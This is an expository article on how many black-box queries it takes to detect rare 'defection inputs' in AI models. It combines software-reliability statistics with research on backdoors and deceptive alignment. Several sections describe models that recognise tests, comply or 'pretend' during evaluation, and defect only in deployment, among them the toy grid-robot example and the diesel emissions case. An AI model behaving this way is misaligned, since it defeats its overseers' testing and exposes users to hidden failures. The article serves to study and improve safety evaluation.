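# Query complexity of finding rare defection inputs by black-box testing

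## Rare defection inputs and the testing problem

In black-box testing, a tester submits inputs to an AI model and reads its outputs without seeing its weights or internal activations. Safety practice relies heavily on this method, but a model can behave well on almost every input and badly on a few that a finite set of tests can miss. How many tests it takes to catch such a model is a question of query complexity, which in theoretical computer science measures how many times an algorithm must query an unknown object, ignoring computation time between queries.

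In a simple example, a model accepts K = 1,000,000 inputs and answers each with "approve" or "refuse". The reference hypothesis is the function that answers every input acceptably. The model under test gives the same answers on 999,997 inputs but approves the other three, which it should refuse. A tester who picks 1,000 inputs at random has about a 0.3% chance of including at least one of those three. If the sample includes none of them, the results are identical to those of a flawless model.

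The three bad inputs are defection inputs, and together they form the defection region, S. A trigger is whatever feature of an input puts it in S, such as a date, a phrase or an odd combination of circumstances. How rare S is depends on where the inputs come from. The test mass ε is the probability that an input from the test distribution lies in S, here 3 in 1,000,000. The deployment mass δ is the same probability for inputs the model receives in use, and it can differ from ε. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If snow is the trigger, ε is small and δ is close to 1.

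Even when ε and δ are equal, the number of deployed uses, N, is far larger than the number of tests, m. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

A black-box query consists of one input and the model's answer. The transcript is the list of all queries and answers, and the tester's verdict can depend on the model only through this transcript. A passive tester draws every input independently from a fixed test distribution. An adaptive tester uses earlier answers to choose the next input, and may choose inputs that the test distribution would almost never produce. Both are allowed some failure probability η, the chance of missing a defection region that exists.

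Query complexity is defined relative to a family of models to which the tested model might belong. The query complexity at η is the smallest m for which some tester, using at most m queries, succeeds with probability at least 1 − η on every model in the family. This is a worst-case definition, so doing well on most of the family is not enough. It also does not limit the tester's computation. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) uses the same convention for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and a trigger switches on. Each model evaluation counts as one query, and computation between queries is not counted. A lower bound of this type therefore applies even to testers with unlimited computing power.

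### What "rare" can mean

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same input can get a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. Jones and colleagues define an input's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Sometimes only a few inputs trigger the behaviour, but they always do so, which makes the elicitation probability 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this setting. It uses small language models that always output the top-scoring next token, so each input has one fixed output. The target outputs occur on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs.

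Bad answers can also be rare because the model samples its answers at random. Suppose every input has an elicitation probability of one in a million. No special region of inputs exists to find, yet the danger in use can be the same as if one input in a million always misfired. A tester who draws fresh inputs and samples one answer to each cannot tell these two cases apart, because each draw shows the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ in both. Over a million draws, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63% either way. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and distinguish it from the behaviour frequency, the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at one half, the behaviour frequency is 10⁻⁶ when one input in a million always misfires and zero when every input misfires occasionally. A tester who sees a bad answer can find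 out which case it is by submitting the same input again.

Both rarities can occur together, and then their sample requirements multiply. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, analyse M candidate triggers of which at most one is live. Samples from the live trigger follow a distribution p₁, and samples from the others follow the ordinary distribution p₀. They prove that any test, adaptive or not, whose false-alarm and miss probabilities sum to at most 1/3 needs on the order of M/β samples. Here β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀, which measures how much evidence one sample from the live trigger provides on average. The proof averages over the possible positions of the live trigger. If the tester takes n samples, on average only n/M of them come from the live trigger, so the transcript contains at most nβ/M of information,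 and the tester can do little better than guess until nβ/M reaches a constant.

Suppose the live trigger produces a bad answer 1% of the time and the others never do. Then β is about 0.01, and testing 1,000 candidates takes about 100,000 samples, 100 for each. If each query instead returns the whole distribution of answers, the factor 1/β disappears but M remains. Shihab and colleagues show that even with this access, if each of 1,000 candidate models differs from the common background at a single place, identifying the right one with 90% confidence still takes at least 899 queries.

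### What the tester is trying to do

The modest aim is to detect whether the model has a defection region at all. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formulate backdoor detection this way and prove that, without assumptions about the adversary, no method works universally unless the alphabet of possible values is very small. They do not conclude that detection is hopeless, because particular methods do succeed against particular attacks.

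Finding a defection input means producing an example of one. Hwang and Seok count a search as successful if it returns any trigger that works often enough, whether or not it is the planted one. Finding differs from detection even in a simple case. If the tester knows that exactly one of K inputs is bad, finding it with certainty takes K − 1 queries at worst, because after K − 1 clean answers only one candidate remains. A tester who does not know whether a bad input exists must query that last input too.

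Describing all of S is harder than detecting it, because the tester cannot stop at the first bad answer. If S could be any of the 2ᴷ subsets of the K inputs, the tester must query every input, since each hit-or-miss answer gives at most one bit. Only prior knowledge about the shape of S can reduce the number of queries.

Estimating the mass of S can succeed even when finding an input in S is infeasible. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that applies SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs, to its input. Finding an input that yields one particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random makes it easy to estimate that output's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This estimate requires knowing what the function is, which a strict black-box tester does not. Such a tester can instead count bad answers, but for very rare behaviour the count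 is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies the difficult range as probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is already impractical. In that range, an underestimate hides a real failure, and an overestimate sends auditors after a false alarm.

Judging a single given input, as a monitor does while a model is in use, is a separate problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem because earlier cryptographic work had shown that backdoors can be undetectable to a defender who must flag a whole model without being given a particular input. Unlike a black-box tester, the defender in the paper also sees a complete description of the model.

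### Why deceptive alignment is a hard case

A deceptively aligned model, unlike an accidental defect, has a reason to avoid failing on the test set. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a learned system that has a different objective from the one its training rewards, and that scores well in training to keep that objective from being changed. They give three conditions: the system's objective must extend across training updates, the system must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. They use "defection" for the point when the system stops serving the training objective and pursues its own.

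Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the robot only after the first and second. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, it reaches B only once, because the update permanently redirects it to A. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times. The robot therefore achieves its objective more often by complying in exactly the episodes that count as training.

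The tester therefore cannot treat S as random with respect to the tests. S contains the inputs that the model classifies as non-tests, so ε can be small precisely because δ is large. Wu and Hilton call this "a particularly challenging case". They suggest building an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might receive in deployment, and then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour under it.

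Researchers usually study this problem using backdoors, which are an imperfect proxy. In the game that Christiano and colleagues define, an attacker starts with a function f, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and must produce a function f* that differs from f on that trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of the distribution. In the analogy to deceptive alignment, f is the fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptively aligned one, and the distribution is the training distribution. Defence is possible in the game because the trigger is drawn at random. In deceptive alignment, the trigger instead arises from the model's architecture and training data, which Christiano and colleagues identify as the flaw in their analogy.

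How likely a trained model is to be deceptively aligned is a separate question from how many queries would expose it. When counting queries, the tester treats deceptive alignment only as the alternative to the reference hypothesis, so the model's motive doesn't matter. Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the same point in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* about models whose behaviour depends on features of the test. Some of these models overfitted to those features and others respond to them because it serves an objective, but both kinds behave identically within the test.

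### The argument against testing

The pessimistic case has four premises.

1. The tested model and the reference hypothesis give the same answers outside S.
2. Each test lands in S with probability at most ε.
3. Answers outside S say nothing about S.
4. The number of tests, m, is far below 1/ε.

Therefore the tests cannot tell the two hypotheses apart.

By premise 2, the chance that any of the m tests lands in S is at most mε. If none does, the transcript is the same under both hypotheses, by premises 1 and 3. So the total variation distance between the two transcript distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is also at most mε. Even a tester who reasons perfectly, starting from even odds, therefore guesses right with probability at most (1 + mε)/2. In the opening example, mε is 0.003, which gives a bound of 50.15%.

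The argument depends heavily on premise 4. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests before release. They start from even odds that it is misaligned, and suppose that a misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code on 1% of inputs, both in tests and in use. If it passes every test, the odds of misalignment fall below 1:20,000. If the rate is instead one in a million, passing every test lowers the odds only from 1:1 to 0.999:1.

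The definition of S does not guarantee premise 1. Two models can both behave acceptably outside S and still word their answers differently, and a hidden behaviour that slightly changes ordinary answers would leave evidence in them. Santos-Grueiro's main theorem covers the case where the premise holds fully. If two hypotheses match on everything the test can observe, no behavioural test can distinguish them, however much data it collects. This follows almost immediately from the theorem's assumptions, which include the existence of such a pair. Whether real models come in such pairs is an open question, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional.

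Premise 2 is true for a passive tester by the definition of test mass, but it is a substantial claim for an adaptive tester because it implies that the tester cannot direct its queries toward defection inputs.

Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. Taken literally it is slightly false, since a clean answer at least rules out the input just tried. It can rule out much more if S has structure. For example, if the trigger is a phrase that always works, one clean answer to an input containing a candidate phrase rules out that phrase in every other input. Ordinary answers can also help the tester find the trigger. Hwang and Seok construct a family of 48 image classifiers, each with exactly one working trigger. For most of them, the tester can use the harmless labels returned by failed triggers to work out, digit by digit, which classifier is being tested. Five queries are then enough to identify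 a working trigger in every case, compared with a worst case of 47 when the tester learns only whether each trigger worked. Hwang and Seok obtained the same counts with trained networks. The classifiers differ from one another even where none of them misbehaves, so no single reference hypothesis fits them all and premise 1 also fails. Shihab and colleagues similarly conclude that a huge family of candidate models does not by itself make auditing hard, and that auditing can be easy if each answer reveals many bits about the model.

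When premises 1 and 3 hold, detecting that defection inputs exist and finding one are the same task for a black-box tester. The transcript contains no evidence of a defection region until a query lands in it, and that query is a defection input.

### Recognising a bad answer

These results assume that the tester can recognize a misbehaving answer. Srivastava explicitly assumes that the safe and unsafe models share no possible answers on any input in S, so a single test in S is enough to tell them apart. If the two distributions of answers on S instead differ by a total variation distance of at most c, the signal from one passive query shrinks from ε to cε. (Srivastava's proposition states c as a minimum, but the proof needs it as a maximum.) With c = 0.1 in the opening example, the number of random tests needed before the transcript starts to be informative rises from roughly 330,000 to 3.3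 million.

A well-meaning coding assistant also writes insecure code now and then, so a single vulnerability does not prove defection, and the tester has to compare rates. Wu and Hilton would avoid such false positives by defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not trigger it by accident, but this definition excludes lesser misbehaviour. Because benign and defecting behaviour can overlap, a tester in practice needs at least as many queries as the bounds that assume perfect recognition, and often more.

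Kovařík and colleagues model the extreme case, in which a misaligned system can comply, defect or "pretend". Pretending means doing whatever best serves the system's objective at no risk of detection, and to the evaluator it looks the same as compliance. In their model a misaligned system never has a reason to comply, because pretending serves its objective better without added risk. For misbehaviour of this kind c is 0, and the evaluator could run any number of tests without detecting it.

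## How many random tests are needed

Suppose a tester draws m inputs independently from the distribution the model will face in deployment, so that ε and δ are equal. Suppose also that every defection input produces a bad answer, which the tester always recognises. The number of tests needed can then be calculated exactly.

Each draw misses the defection region with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the chance that all m of them miss is (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the probability that a defective model ends up with a clean record, and the tester wants it to be at most η. Taking logarithms of (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ η and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

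m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For small ε, the denominator ε + ε²/2 + … is nearly ε, so about ln(1/η)/ε tests are needed. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the exact formula gives 4,603 tests and the approximation gives 4,606.

Better analysis of the answers cannot reduce the number of tests needed as long as a clean transcript from a defective model looks just like one from a flawless model. The tester could miss fewer defective models only by rejecting some models with clean transcripts, and it would then reject flawless models at the same rate as defective models with clean transcripts.

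The number of tests needed depends more strongly on the rarity of the defection region than on the confidence required. Moving from 95% to 99.9999% confidence multiplies the number of tests by only 4.6, because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/η. Making the defection region ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. The average wait for the first bad answer is 1/ε tests, but a tester who stops at that point still misses the defection region about 37% of the time.

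### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper bound on ε when m random tests find no failures. If ε were above 3/m, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The bound is therefore about 3/m at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three, and about 4.6/m at 99% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both multiples for engineers who work under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems.

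| Test mass ε | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 99% at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 77 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 13 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 5.3 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.61 million | 53 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46.1 million | 1.5 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.61 billion | 146 years |

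A 99% confidence level describes the test procedure. The probability that ε lies below the bound also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so it need not be 99%. If the tester starts out treating every value of ε between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the two figures are nearly equal, and a 99% probability that ε is below 10⁻³ requires 4,602 clean tests. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the same number.

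The test counts in the middle rows of the table are practical for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test rig for a control algorithm that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that rate, a single core finishes the 4.61 million tests for ε = 10⁻⁶ in about four hours. Most of that time is spent checking the answers, since the algorithm alone ran about a million cases per second. Ashmore also points out that some programs have so few possible inputs that a tester can try all of them. Three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags make about 134 million combinations, which a 32-core machine can test in under a day.

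### Tests compared with deployed uses

Whether a given ε matters depends on how often people will use the model. A defective model does harm only if it passes all m tests and then meets a defection input at least once in N deployed uses. The probability of both is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

If ε is large, the model almost certainly fails a test. If ε is tiny, it passes but probably never misbehaves in use either. The worst value lies in between. To find it, write x for 1 − ε, so that the expression becomes xᵐ − xᵐ⁺ᴺ. Its derivative is zero where xᴺ = m/(m + N), and substituting this back gives the worst-case probability:

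(m/(m + N))^(m/N) · N/(m + N).

When the number of uses N equals the number of tests m, a model with the worst ε has a ½ chance of passing the tests and then a ½ chance of failing in use, or 25% overall. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 uses, that ε is about 0.0007. When N = 9m, the worst model passes with probability 77% and then fails in use with probability 90%, or about 70% overall.

Low risk requires far more tests than deployed uses. When m is much larger than N, the formula is close to N/(em), where e is about 2.718, so the risk falls only in proportion to the number of tests. A 1% risk requires about 36 tests for every deployed use. Language models have far more uses than tests. With 1,000 tests before release and a billion uses on the first day, the worst-case probability is above 99.99%, which occurs when ε is about 1.4 in 100 million.

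This guarantee covers the least favourable ε but doesn't assign it a probability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, instead calculate the probability that a program with a clean record will keep running without failure. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and an observer initially treated all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

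### What a clean record does to the odds

A tester with a prior belief about whether the model defects can use Bayes' theorem to update that belief. Suppose the model either never defects or has test mass ε, meaning that it defects on a random test with probability ε. A model that never defects always passes all m independent tests, while one with test mass ε passes them all with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds that the model defects by (1 − ε)ᵐ.

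Suppose the tester gives defection a 10% probability, which is odds of 1:9, and ε is 10⁻⁶. After 100,000 clean tests, the odds are multiplied by about 0.905, and the probability of defection falls only to 9.1%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 2.4 million clean tests. If ε were 10⁻⁴ instead, the same 100,000 tests would reduce the probability to about 1 in 200,000.

The result depends almost entirely on ε, which the tester does not know. Software engineers have studied this quantity as "testability", which Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe as the probability that a program fails under test if it contains at least one fault. If an engineer could show that any fault must have a testability of at least, say, 10⁻⁴, tests without failures would quickly become strong evidence that the program has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo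 (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, object that engineers usually cannot show this, because experiments cannot rule out a very rare kind of fault that has never been observed.

Without such a minimum, clean tests mostly lower the probability of common defects and barely change that of rare ones. Suppose the tester assigns a 5% probability to a defect with ε = 10⁻³, 5% to one with ε = 10⁻⁶, and 90% to no defect. After 100,000 clean tests, the more common defect is practically ruled out, but the rarer one still has a probability of 4.8%. In a worked example by Bishop and colleagues, an assessor starts with 10% confidence that a program has no faults and 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.0005. A thousand clean tests raise the confidence that it has no faults only to about 15%, under the least favourable assumptions about the assessor's other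 beliefs.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit decades ago. Civil aviation requires critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

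Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to confirm such a requirement by testing. They start from the same formula as above. For a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is then:

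| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies, and that waiting for one failure gives a statistically poor estimate. A tester who wanted 99% confidence from a test with no failures would have to run it for about 4.6 times as long.

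The difficulty comes from the number of inputs as much as from the number of hours. A flight controller that reads ten inputs per second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that handles one input per day has a much easier target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.14 million years for the flight controller and 1.32 years for the slower system. They exclude such slow systems because engineers would not usually class them as real-time.

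#### Extrapolating from past repairs

One proposed alternative was to use a program's debugging history. A team tests the program until it fails, repairs the fault and continues, and a reliability-growth model extrapolates the falling failure rate to the final version. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates implies that the team would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control target. The 23rd bug alone would show up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slower system with one input per minute, tested a thousand times faster than real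 time, it would still take 19 to 66 years. These figures assume that the trend continues exactly, far beyond the data.

Growth models have this problem because testing finds the common faults first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

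A repair can also introduce a new fault, and tests run before the repair cannot show whether it did. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the clean tests since the last change, so every repair resets m to zero. The same reasoning applies to a model that developers retrain after finding a bad answer, unless they can show that the retraining left its other behaviour unchanged.

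#### Voting among several versions

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. About a million tests per version would then support a claim that the whole system's failure rate is this low, which no feasible test of the whole system could confirm.

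The calculation assumes that versions fail independently, which experiments have contradicted. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood adds that even versions written with no shared influence will fail together if some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, since one version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard.

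Testers also cannot measure how often the versions fail together, because joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. Voting improves reliability in the experiments, but testers cannot establish by how much when failure rates are this low.

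### Evidence from before the tests

Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing alone cannot support such claims. In one of their examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have already given it a 46% chance before the test began. The test adds only four percentage points, so the case has to rest on other evidence, such as how the system was built.

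Littlewood and colleagues later found a better use for such evidence. Careful design, inspection and proof aim to leave no faults at all, so what they support is a probability that the system is fault-free. Call this probability π. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving N uses as

π + (1 − π)(1 − ε)ᴺ,

where ε is the failure probability per use if the system does have a fault. The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but π does not depend on N. Someone who is 90% sure that a system has no faults can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will never fail, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo note that reaching the same assurance over 10,000 uses from a failure rate alone would require showing that the rate is no higher than about 10⁻⁵.

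Clean tests then improve on π. Strigini and Povyakalo look for the value of ε that makes the prediction after m clean tests as pessimistic as possible, so the assessor has to justify only π and not a full set of beliefs about ε. They prove that concentrating all the remaining probability on a single value of ε gives the worst case. The predicted chance of surviving N further uses is

[π + (1 − π)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ᴺ] / [π + (1 − π)(1 − ε)ᵐ],

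at the ε that makes it smallest. When N = m, this is about 83% for π = 0.5 and 97% for π = 0.9. When N = 9m and π = 0.9, it is still about 93%. With no prior evidence of faultlessness, the worst-case chance of passing and then failing at that ratio was 70%. A π of 0.9 cuts it by a factor of ten. If N is a million times m, however, the prediction falls back to almost exactly π, and the tests have added nothing.

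This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend it in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case predictions of failure-free operation for wider collections of prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to crashes per mile in self-driving cars.

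Rushby and colleagues use the argument to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft type after only about 1,000 test flights, when a successful type may make 100 million flights or more. On their account, the regulator at first needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without failure, their flights count as evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a lower bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Staging keeps N close to m at each step and exposes common defects while few copies are in use. But a defect with ε = 10⁻⁸ will still usually appear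 only after tens of millions of uses, when the fleet is large.

A simple backup can strengthen the case further. Littlewood considers a complex primary system that fails on one demand in 10,000, a rate that testing can confirm, and a simple backup that has a 99% chance of being perfect. If the backup's imperfection is independent of the primary's failures, both fail together on at most one demand in a million, even if an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary does. This independence is easier to accept than independence between the failures of two versions of one program, because it concerns whether the backup has any fault, not which inputs make both systems fail.

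#### How far prior evidence reaches

All of this requires a defensible value of π. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support for one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of falling short. Strigini and Povyakalo add that nobody knows for certain that the earlier products were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without trouble. They consider expert judgement a weak substitute because people learn to estimate probabilities well through frequent, rapid feedback, as weather forecasters do, and software assessors rarely get such feedback.

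Being fairly confident in a low failure rate is also not enough. Bishop and colleagues show that, without any tests, an assessor who wants to use 10⁻³ as a conservative estimate of the failure probability must be 99.91% sure that the true value is below 10⁻⁴, because the remaining 0.09% of doubt has to allow for a system that fails every time. A few tests help a great deal. An assessor who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can claim only about 0.0105 before testing, but 0.00057 after 50 tests without a failure. Further tests cannot bring the claim below 0.0005 unless the assessor also holds some belief about smaller values, such as a chance that the system is perfect.

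The safety software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows how modest the resulting claims can be. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, despite extensive analysis of the code and the production process. The regulators relaxed the requirement to one in 1,000 after a review found that the separate hardware backup could meet more of the overall safety requirement. Later tests on representative inputs supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

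Prior evidence is strongest for small systems with a clear specification. Bishop and colleagues contrast an assessor who thinks a simple, partly verified system may well be perfect with one who knows a system is too complex to be correct but hopes it fails rarely. They expect real experts to find the first belief easier to defend. A large language model resembles the complex system, since it has no complete specification against which anyone could prove it correct. The formula with π still applies, but a high π would need evidence other than the design records and proofs that Bishop and colleagues have in mind.

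In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that software has a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. They also note that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks the answers then matter more than the number of tests.

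### When the bound is harmless

Often nobody needs to rule out a rare failure. The expected number of bad answers in N uses is Nε, and the model reaches users only if it passes all m tests, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The product of these two quantities peaks at about N/(em), when ε is 1/(m + 1). If developers require 10,000 clean tests and the model handles a million requests a day, the worst-case expectation is about 37 bad answers a day. For a service that recommends films, this is a minor nuisance, and users' complaints will reveal the problem long before a larger test set would have.

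The same number is alarming if one bad answer can kill someone or release a dangerous secret. Designers can sometimes keep safety from depending on a single component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms.

An average failure rate is reassuring only if failures are also independent. If 37 bad answers occur at random each day, the daily count will seldom be far from 37. If the trigger is a date or a news event that reaches every user at once, all of the year's failures, about 13,400, can occur on a single day. The failure probability then also varies over time, and Ladkin and Littlewood list a constant probability among the conditions for using the formula. They also require that the tester detects every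 failure, that earlier inputs don't affect later answers, and that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. As an example of the last condition, they describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the recorded history doesn't contain that combination, a failure-free record of any length puts no bound on the failure rate for a customer whose inputs occasionally include it.

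## When test inputs differ from deployment inputs

The test counts so far assume the test inputs come from the same distribution as the users' inputs. If the distributions differ, a defection region can be rare in tests but common in use. Kovařík and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode while they ran. For those cars, ε was close to 0 and δ was close to 1, so repeating the standard test would not have exposed them.

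### How far apart ε and δ can be

Let τ be the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions. The probability of any set of inputs, including S, differs between the two by at most τ, so

δ − ε ≤ τ.

Suppose a test set contains 60% exam questions, 30% programming tasks and 10% casual conversation, while deployment contains 10%, 40% and 50%. If each kind of input has the same distribution in both, τ is 0.5, the total extra weight that deployment gives to programming (0.1) and conversation (0.4). A model that misbehaves on every conversation input and no others has a gap of 0.4. To reach the maximum of 0.5, it would also have to misbehave on every programming task.

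The inequality limits the difference between ε and δ but not their ratio. If τ = 0.01, ε can be zero while δ is 0.01, so one use in a hundred fails even though testing never finds a failure. By the rule of three, m clean tests give an upper bound on δ of about 3/m + τ at 95% confidence, which stays above τ however large m is. For τ = 0.01, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.0103 and a million give 0.010003.

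The gap also determines how well S separates tests from real use. Take an even mix of test and deployment inputs, and let the model guess "deployment" whenever an input lies in S and "test" otherwise. It is right on a share δ of the deployment inputs and a share 1 − ε of the tests, so its accuracy is

(1 + δ − ε)/2.

No guessing rule can have an accuracy above (1 + τ)/2, so an accuracy of 55% already permits a gap of 0.10. Santos-Grueiro requires only that a model's behaviour depend on something correlated, however weakly, with the test setting, and this formula shows how large a gap a weak correlation allows.

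Two models that tell tests from deployment with 55% accuracy can pose very different risks. If ε is 0.45 and δ is 0.55, the first few tests will expose the model. If ε is 0 and δ is 0.10, the model passes any number of tests and then misbehaves on about one in ten deployment inputs. The tester therefore needs to know what fraction of deployment inputs the model can recognize while almost never mistaking a test for one.

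### What the gap costs a passive tester

Srivastava derives a lower bound on any passive tester's error in estimating deployment risk, which is the average loss per use on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe model's average loss is ℓ₁ on inputs in S and ℓ₀ on all others, and the loss gap L is the difference between the two. The proof has four steps.

1. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that give the same answers outside S. On a single test input they can differ only if the input lies in S, so the total variation distance between their answers is at most ε.
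2. Submit the same m random inputs to both models. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the inputs lands in S and the two transcripts are identical. The distance between the transcript distributions is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. The safe model has a deployment risk of ℓ₀. At least a share δ of deployed inputs lie in S, so the unsafe model's risk differs from this by at least δL.
4. Toss a fair coin to decide which model the tester faces. However the tester forms an estimate, it falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. Each such estimate is off by at least δL/2.

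Multiplying the two quantities in the last step gives an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is the two-point method, associated with Lucien Le Cam. Anyone who could estimate the risk accurately could tell the two models apart, and step 2 limits how well anyone can do that. The larger of the errors on the two models is at least their average over the coin toss, so the bound holds in the worst case.

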